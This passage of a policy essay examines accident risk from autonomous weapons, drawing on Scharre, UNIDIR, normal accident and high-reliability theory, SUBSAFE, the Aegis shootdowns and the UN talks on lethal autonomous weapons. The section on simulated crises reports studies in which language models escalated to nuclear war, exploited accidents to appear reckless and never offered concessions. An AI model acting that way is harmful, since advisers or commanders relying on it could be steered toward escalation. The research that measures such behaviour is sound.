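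Bradford Tousley, an official at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, told Scharre that he was not worried about a flash war because weapons have to cross physical space. Even a hypersonic missile might take twenty minutes to fly 700 miles, whereas trading programs act in a fraction of a second. The objection is serious, but it compares a whole missile flight with a single trade. The fall in the Dow took about thirteen minutes, and an automatic pause stopped it rather than a person. The danger depends on whether people can understand a failure before it does its damage. Tousley made an exception for electronic warfare and cyberspace, where a bad event can unfold in milliseconds.

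In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, Scharre largely accepted the physical limits. He thought a missile exchange might take several hours and a ground invasion at least days. He estimated that large-scale fighting too fast for people to manage was perhaps thirty or forty years away, except in cyberspace.

Past incidents also suggest that one attack does not easily start a war. Scharre lists several drones that countries shot down over their own territory without a wider conflict, including an American one over Syria in 2015. He suspects this was because nobody disputed whose airspace it was, and that a shootdown over contested islands could go differently. In all these past cases, people had time to decide whether to retaliate. Heather Roff, a researcher at Arizona State University, told him she worried less about a single machine than about linked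 ones, where allowing one to defend itself could set off the others.

### Petrov's false alarm

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that five American nuclear missiles were on their way. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, was supposed to report an attack to his superiors, who would have had only minutes to respond. Petrov thought the odds of a real attack were even. But the satellite system was new, an attack with five missiles made no sense, and ground radars had detected nothing. He reported a malfunction. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected off clouds for missile launches.

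Scharre argues that a machine in Petrov's place would have done whatever its programmers had told it to do. Petrov did use knowledge that the warning system lacked. However, he could not launch anything himself, and Scharre concedes that nobody knows what his superiors would have done if he had reported an attack. A program that required confirmation from the radars would not have acted on the alarm either. And one correct judgment cannot show how often people judge alarms correctly, especially when other crews, such as the Patriot operators, had learned to trust the machine.

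The interviewer at 80,000 Hours asked whether a modern language model might have reasoned as Petrov did. Scharre said that it might, but that nobody could tell how reliably, because there are no examples of a surprise nuclear attack to train or test it on. He preferred to have a model look for reasons an alarm might be false and leave the decision to a person.

### Simulated crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play 21 games as leaders of rival nuclear powers. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing actions ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The simulation occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only the side that had made the move knew it was an accident.

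Such accidents happened in 86 percent of the games. Some models tried to exploit the accidents, reasoning that their opponents would now think them reckless. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because an accident had escalated a lesser move. No model ever chose any of the eight available concessions, and opponents backed down after only a quarter of nuclear-level moves. Deadlines seemed to matter too. GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in 17 percent of the games without a deadline and in every game with one, though Payne notes that the scenarios also differed between the two sets.

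These results support the claim that an opponent may mistake an accident for a deliberate attack. They do not show how much the accidents added to the escalation, because every game allowed accidents and the models were already aggressive. People did not play the same games for comparison, but Payne cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

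Escalation also varies by model. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes tests in which Llama 3.1 8B escalated far more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In another test, a simulated fourteen-day crisis, no model de-escalated over the course of the game. These findings are more relevant to machines that advise or replace commanders than to a weapon like Harpy, which follows a targeting rule and has no strategy.

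### A person as the fail-safe

Scharre proposes keeping a person who approves each attack. In Perrow's terms, this loosens the coupling, because one wrong attack no longer leads automatically to the next. Scharre compares the person to a circuit breaker on a stock exchange, though an exchange can halt every trader, while a person can halt only one side's weapon.

Scharre's best example comes from the Kosovo war. In April 1999, an American aircrew was guiding a missile towards a suspected Serbian radar. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture cleared and showed what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the weapons officer steered the missile into an empty field.

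Scharre also cited chess, where in 2016 he thought a person and a program together could beat either alone. He noted that with only 30 to 60 seconds per move, the person added nothing and might introduce errors, and he expected that people would need more time per move to be useful as programs improved. The comparison is now dated because chess programs are so strong that a human partner has very little to correct. A better reason for keeping a person involved is that war, unlike chess, has no fixed rules and doesn't give either side complete information.

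For Scharre, the main question is how much damage a failure could do. He calls the common objection that people make mistakes too, perhaps more than machines, a red herring. If a machine does part of the job better, he argues, the military should automate that part and still keep a person to step in, as airlines keep pilots in aircraft that mostly fly themselves.

Damage potential alone cannot settle the choice, because the probability of failure matters too. Suppose a weapon with human approval hits one wrong target in every 1,000 missions, while an autonomous one fails once in 100,000 missions but then hits twenty. On average, the autonomous weapon hits a fifth as many wrong targets. A commander might still prefer human approval, since losing twenty friendly vehicles at once could lose a battle and nobody can be sure that the failure rate is really 1 in 100,000.

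### When a person is too slow or out of reach

Scharre accepts that a mass missile attack can come too fast for a person to approve each shot. At least 30 countries have defences that can fire on their own in such an attack while a person watches. He considers their risks more manageable because they defend crewed ships, vehicles and bases, do not target people, and have operators nearby who can physically disable them. Some defences can still wait for approval. The American C-RAM system, which shoots down rockets and mortar shells, automatically marks off zones around friendly aircraft, and a person then confirms each target.

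Jamming is a harder problem, because a person who has lost contact with a weapon can neither approve an attack nor stop one. Scharre describes three ways to program an uncrewed vehicle for a loss of contact. A fail-safe vehicle attacks only targets that a person has already approved, and defends itself only by non-lethal means. A fail-dangerous vehicle may also use limited lethal force in self-defence. A fail-deadly vehicle may seek out and attack new targets. Scharre sees some case for the fail-dangerous setting but doubts that militaries need the fail-deadly one for attack. He argues that jamming rarely cuts off all communication, and that a person in a nearby vehicle could approve targets over a short, slow link. A grainy 12-kilobyte picture is enough to tell a tank from a bus, and a link of 50 kilobits per second, about the speed of a 1990s modem, can send one every two seconds.

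The war in Ukraine gives this some support. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that people still remotely controlled most of the tens of thousands of drones on the front lines. Both armies fly some drones on fibre-optic cables, which radio jamming cannot affect. Jamming has therefore not forced them to hand most targeting decisions to the drones, though it still gives an advantage to drones that can finish an attack without a link.

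Even the fail-dangerous setting could lead to escalation. If each side's vehicles may fire only in self-defence, a vehicle that misidentifies a manoeuvre as an attack can still start an exchange of fire, and nobody could stop it while the link is down.

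## The UNIDIR report and whether careful organisations can prevent these accidents

Scharre would keep a person in place to stop a failing weapon, but UNIDIR doubted that this would be enough. Its paper *Unintentional risks* (Borrie, 2016) drew on an expert meeting in April 2016, which Scharre and Borrie both attended. UN diplomats had mostly discussed who would answer for an unlawful attack by a machine. Borrie asked them to consider weapons that do not behave as their designers and operators intended, and whether assigning responsibility would be enough to deal with that risk.

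### Five observations

UNIDIR began with Perrow's claim that accidents are inevitable in complex, tightly coupled systems, and applied it to weapons that are out of contact with their operators. A navy may give an underwater drone wide latitude because radio signals barely reach it. If two such drones start reacting to each other, their operators cannot see it happening, so a small fault may become a large one before anyone knows about it.

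UNIDIR thought machine learning would add more hidden interactions. A trained network's behaviour depends on many internal numbers that no programmer chose, so reading the code does not reveal what the network will do. UNIDIR gave the example, which it admitted may be apocryphal, of a network that seemed to recognise tanks but had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. Such a system can pass its tests and then fail when the weather changes. Similarly, a weapon might work well in an area where every vehicle is hostile, but then attack an ambulance that enters the area.

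UNIDIR wrote that nobody could formally prove how a machine learning system would behave, and that methods for interpreting one were crude. That was a fair description in 2016. A year later, Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford proved several properties of small neural networks designed to keep drones from colliding with other aircraft. For example, they proved that a network would advise a sharp right turn if another aircraft was close and approaching from the left. Researchers have since verified larger networks and can now identify many of the concepts a network represents internally. But a proof needs an exact statement of what the system must do. An engineer can write the rule about turning right as a formula using distances and angles, but nobody can write one that separates every picture of an army truck from every picture of an ambulance.

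Safety also competes with other aims. Nuclear forces must never launch by mistake, yet they must be ready to launch within minutes, and precautions against a mistaken launch can interfere with that readiness. A commander who wants surprise may order an autonomous drone to stop transmitting, and its operators then cannot tell if it is attacking the wrong targets. Commanders also don't want their weapons to be too predictable, because the enemy could exploit that.

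UNIDIR shared Perrow's view that backup equipment can cause accidents, and noted that people may also take more risks when they have it. The political scientist Scott Sagan described a military example in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). In the 1960s the US Air Force kept a B-52 bomber circling near its early-warning radar at Thule, Greenland. If contact with the base was lost, the aircrew could report whether the Soviets had destroyed it or its communications had failed. In January 1968 the bomber, which was carrying four hydrogen bombs, caught fire and crashed a few miles from the base. If it had hit the radar, the backup itself would have cut off contact with the base.

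Backups can still be worth having. Suppose a safeguard fails one time in 100. Two independent safeguards would fail together one time in 10,000. If a tenth of the failures have a cause that disables both, they would fail together about one time in 900. A designer who assumed independence would underestimate how often both fail by a factor of about eleven, but both would still fail together only about one-ninth as often as a single safeguard fails.

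Finally, UNIDIR observed that designers build their own values and biases into a system, such as when they decide how much risk is acceptable. Patriot's programmers, for example, used very broad criteria for anti-radiation missiles, which made the computer less likely to miss a missile but more likely to mistake an aircraft for one.

### Can operators correct what they cannot see?

UNIDIR drew on David Woods, who studies how people work with automation, to list three conditions under which machines surprise their operators. The machine acts without an immediate instruction, the operators have gaps in their understanding of it, and it gives them little information about what it is doing or will do next. An autonomous weapon that is out of contact with its operators meets all three. The operators must deal with whatever the designers did not expect, with less information than if they were doing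 the job themselves. UNIDIR warned that they could become "designated scapegoats" for systems they could not reasonably understand.

UNIDIR and Scharre disagree less than it first seems. A person who approves each attack only has to recognise the target, not understand the software, as the aircrew over Kosovo did when they saw a church steeple. UNIDIR's objection applies more strongly to a human on the loop, who has to notice a problem while the weapon is already firing. It also applies to a human in the loop who sees only a symbol on a screen, like the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado.

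### High-reliability theory

A more hopeful theory came from the University of California, Berkeley, where Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear power plants in the 1980s. They wanted to know why some organisations ran such hazardous systems with so few accidents. They found that people in these organisations constantly looked for small errors, reported their own mistakes and trained all the time. On a carrier, even a junior sailor who sees something wrong on the deck can stop a landing.

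Sagan set this theory against Perrow's, and UNIDIR reproduced his comparison. These are some of the main differences:

| Question | High-reliability theory | Normal accident theory |
|---|---|---|
| Does safety come first? | It can, if leaders want it to | It competes with other aims |
| Do backups help? | They make a reliable system out of unreliable parts | They often cause accidents |
| Who should decide when something goes wrong? | People on the spot | Complexity requires people on the spot, but tight coupling requires central control |
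| Do organisations learn from accidents? | Yes, by trial and error and simulation | Blame and faulty reports get in the way |

Perrow thought the conflict over who should decide had no solution, because operators need freedom to investigate a strange fault but in a tightly coupled system must also follow a set procedure immediately. The Berkeley group replied that carrier crews do both. They follow rank in routine work, and when the pace rises they defer to whoever knows most about the problem. Crews need long practice together to do this, and they cannot get it with a weapon they lose contact with after launch.

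Sagan tested the two theories on American nuclear weapons. He considered this a hard test for Perrow's theory, because leaders had strong reasons to put safety first and no accidental war had happened. He found a long series of near misses. On 28 October 1962, as the Cuban missile crisis was ending, radar operators in New Jersey reported that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Florida. Commanders learned the alarm was false when no explosion followed. Someone had been running a test tape of a simulated attack just as a satellite came over the horizon.

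Sagan concluded that the record fitted Perrow's theory better. A defender of high-reliability theory could count the same incidents as successes, since none led to war. Deciding between the two theories would require knowing how often a safeguard stopped the trouble and how often it was luck. In the Florida case it seems to have been neither, because the warning came too late for anyone to do much about it.

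### The Navy's submarine programme

Scharre's best example of a high-reliability organisation is SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety programme. The Navy started it after USS Thresher sank during a test dive in April 1963, killing all 129 people on board. Investigators thought a pipe had probably burst and sprayed water on electrical equipment, which shut down the reactor. When the crew tried to blow the water out of the ballast tanks, ice seems to have blocked the air lines. If this account is right, the sinking was close to a normal accident in Perrow's sense.

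SUBSAFE covers only the parts that keep water out and bring a submarine back to the surface. Builders must keep written evidence that each of these parts is made of the right material and was properly installed. The inspectors who check this evidence do not report to the programme's managers, and a submarine that lacks the evidence does not get a certificate.

Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan described the results to Congress in October 2003. From 1915 to 1963 the Navy had lost sixteen submarines to causes other than combat, about one every three years. Since then it had lost only USS Scorpion, which sank in 1968 and had not been certified by SUBSAFE. No certified submarine sank in the two decades after the testimony either, although USS San Francisco struck an underwater mountain in 2005 and USS Connecticut struck another in 2021. One sailor died on the San Francisco, but both submarines reached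 port.

This comparison makes the programme look slightly more effective than it was, because most of the sixteen were early, primitive submarines. Only three of them sank between 1946 and 1963. Even at that lower rate, the Navy would have lost about seven more in the next forty years, and the chance of losing no more than one would have been about 1 percent. The improvement is too large to attribute to luck, though better designs and navigation probably helped too.

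### Aegis, Iran Air 655 and the Gettysburg

Aegis, the radar and missile system on American cruisers and destroyers, is much closer to an autonomous weapon. Before a deployment, a ship's officers write rules for which threats the computer may engage and how much human approval it needs. In most settings, a person must act before Aegis launches a missile. In a setting called Auto-Special, it has a human on the loop, meaning that it fires by itself at anything that meets its criteria unless somebody stops it. According to Scharre, who visited Aegis crews for *Army of None*, the Aegis officers had tested their rules and knew where the automation might go wrong, whereas the Patriot crews of 2003 had learned to trust theirs.

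Scharre's contrast is convincing as a description of training, but the accident record is weaker evidence for it. Aegis ships hit the wrong aircraft in 1988 and again after Yemen's Houthi movement began its attacks in late 2023. Between those dates they rarely fired at anything in combat, so they had few chances to make the same mistake.

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. Seven minutes later the cruiser shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. The crew thought it was an F-14 fighter descending towards them, but the ship's recordings showed that the airliner was climbing and sending a civilian code. An operator had reported a military code, probably because the ship's IFF equipment was still pointed at the airport and had picked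 up another aircraft there. The large screens did not show altitude, so the crew had to read it from a smaller display and work out whether it was rising or falling. The Navy's investigation concluded that stress and the expectation of an attack had probably led them to misread correct data.

On 22 December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg mistook a Navy F/A-18 for an enemy missile and shot it down over the Red Sea. Both crew members ejected and survived. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, a missile also narrowly missed a second F/A-18, whose crew watched it fall into the sea. The ship's strike group had entered the Red Sea a week earlier. Hours before the shootdown, it had launched its first attack on the Houthis, who responded with drones and cruise missiles sooner than the crew expected.

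According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), the Navy's investigation traced the accident to several mistakes in quick succession, and to equipment failures and hurried training over a much longer period. The Navy's summary cited a lack of opportunities for integrated training. Officials stressed that this and three other mishaps on the same deployment were preventable, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025). They may be right, but high-reliability theory assumes that an organisation will keep up its training, and here the Navy did not.

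On both ships the captain, not the Aegis system, decided to fire, so the shootdowns show that a human in the loop cannot always prevent a wrong attack. The Vincennes case also gives some support to automation. A computer with a rule against firing on a climbing aircraft that sends a civilian code would not have fired on the airliner, though an enemy who learned of the rule could have exploited it.

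### Could the same methods make autonomous weapons safe?

Scharre doubts that careful organisations can prevent these accidents. High-reliability organisations learn by doing the same dangerous work every day, and a carrier crew can practise landings all year. Militaries rarely fight, and when they do, the enemy tries to surprise them. The Gettysburg's failure in its first days of combat supports this view. Scharre also argues that these organisations depend on people who notice when something is odd and depart from the plan. An autonomous weapon carries out its program without such people, even in situations its designers never imagined.

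One possible reply comes from SUBSAFE, which relies less on improvisation than on strict inspection of a few vital parts. A military could certify an autonomous weapon similarly, by proving that it cannot fire outside a set area, after a set time or more than a set number of times. Engineers could put these limits in separate hardware that cuts power to the launcher, so an error in the targeting software could not override them. The engineers would not have to predict every trick the enemy might use.

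The weapon could still attack the wrong targets within its limits, and an enemy could defeat the limit on area by sending false navigation signals. But a counter that stops the weapon after two shots needs no outside signal, and it would limit the damage each weapon could do even if nobody understood the fault. A thousand weapons with the same fault could still do great harm, so the military would also have to limit how many it used at once.

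### Rules for preventing accidents

UNIDIR offered governments three options. First, they could ban autonomous weapons, or suspend their use until countries agreed on how to prevent accidents and verify that the methods worked. UNIDIR wanted the burden of proof to fall on those who wished to introduce the weapons, but thought a ban was unlikely. Second, governments could agree on technical standards for testing, risk assessment, training and fail-safes, although UNIDIR suspected that reliable fail-safes were a "pipe dream". Third, they could at least discuss accidents in the existing UN talks. A ban would prevent these accidents most directly, but countries would lose whatever protection the weapons provide. Standards would help only if testers could show that a weapon met them, and discussion alone would not prevent accidents.

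The Pentagon already has its own standards in Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The revised directive requires realistic tests against an opponent who adapts, and new tests after software changes. If a weapon cannot complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, it must stop or request further instructions. Designers must reduce the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to unintended engagements. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use, but the deputy secretary can waive the review when the military need is urgent. The directive sets no maximum failure rate, and it applies only to the United States.

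The UN talks take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where any government can block a decision. For a time, their drafts covered accidents in some detail. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the convention's group of government experts, called for realistic testing, measures against automation bias and training to reduce unintended engagements. It would also have limited the area, duration and number of attacks, and required a way to deactivate the weapon in time. By June 2026 the draft also required a weapon's operation to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged governments to keep these requirements.

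Governments removed many of them at the last session. *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in the South Korean weekly Hankyoreh 21, compared the June draft with the report that the experts adopted on 4 September. The adopted report omits the four requirements, the limit on the number of attacks, and a ban on using weapons whose effects nobody could anticipate and limit. Israel's delegates argued that the law requires a reasonable estimate of harm from the information available, and that unexpected things often happen in battle. The American delegates said another rule already covered the ban. Turkey thought absolute predictability was unrealistic for systems that learn, and Pakistan replied that nobody was asking for absolute predictability.

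Israel and Perrow both start from the premise that people cannot foresee everything, but Perrow would have taken it as a reason for stricter limits. The limit on the number of attacks was probably the most serious loss, because it would have worked even when a weapon behaved unpredictably.

According to a transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the group's chair told a preparatory meeting that the report still contained measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life. The report also required that people be able to understand a weapon's use and expected effects.

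The adopted definition covers weapons and other technology "operating together". EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) points out that this could include a network in which different sensors and computers contribute to each attack. That breadth could help prevent accidents, because hidden interactions often arise between separate pieces of equipment. But it would make certification harder, since inspectors could not know in advance which pieces would work together.

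On 21 November 2026 the convention's members decided to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" on autonomous weapons. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that Russia refused the word "negotiate" and objected to "prohibitions and restrictions", so the final text contains neither. The text leaves open whether the instrument will be binding and does not commit members to a rule on accidents. The drafters could bring back the limit on the number of attacks, but because the instrument requires consensus, a single government could block it.
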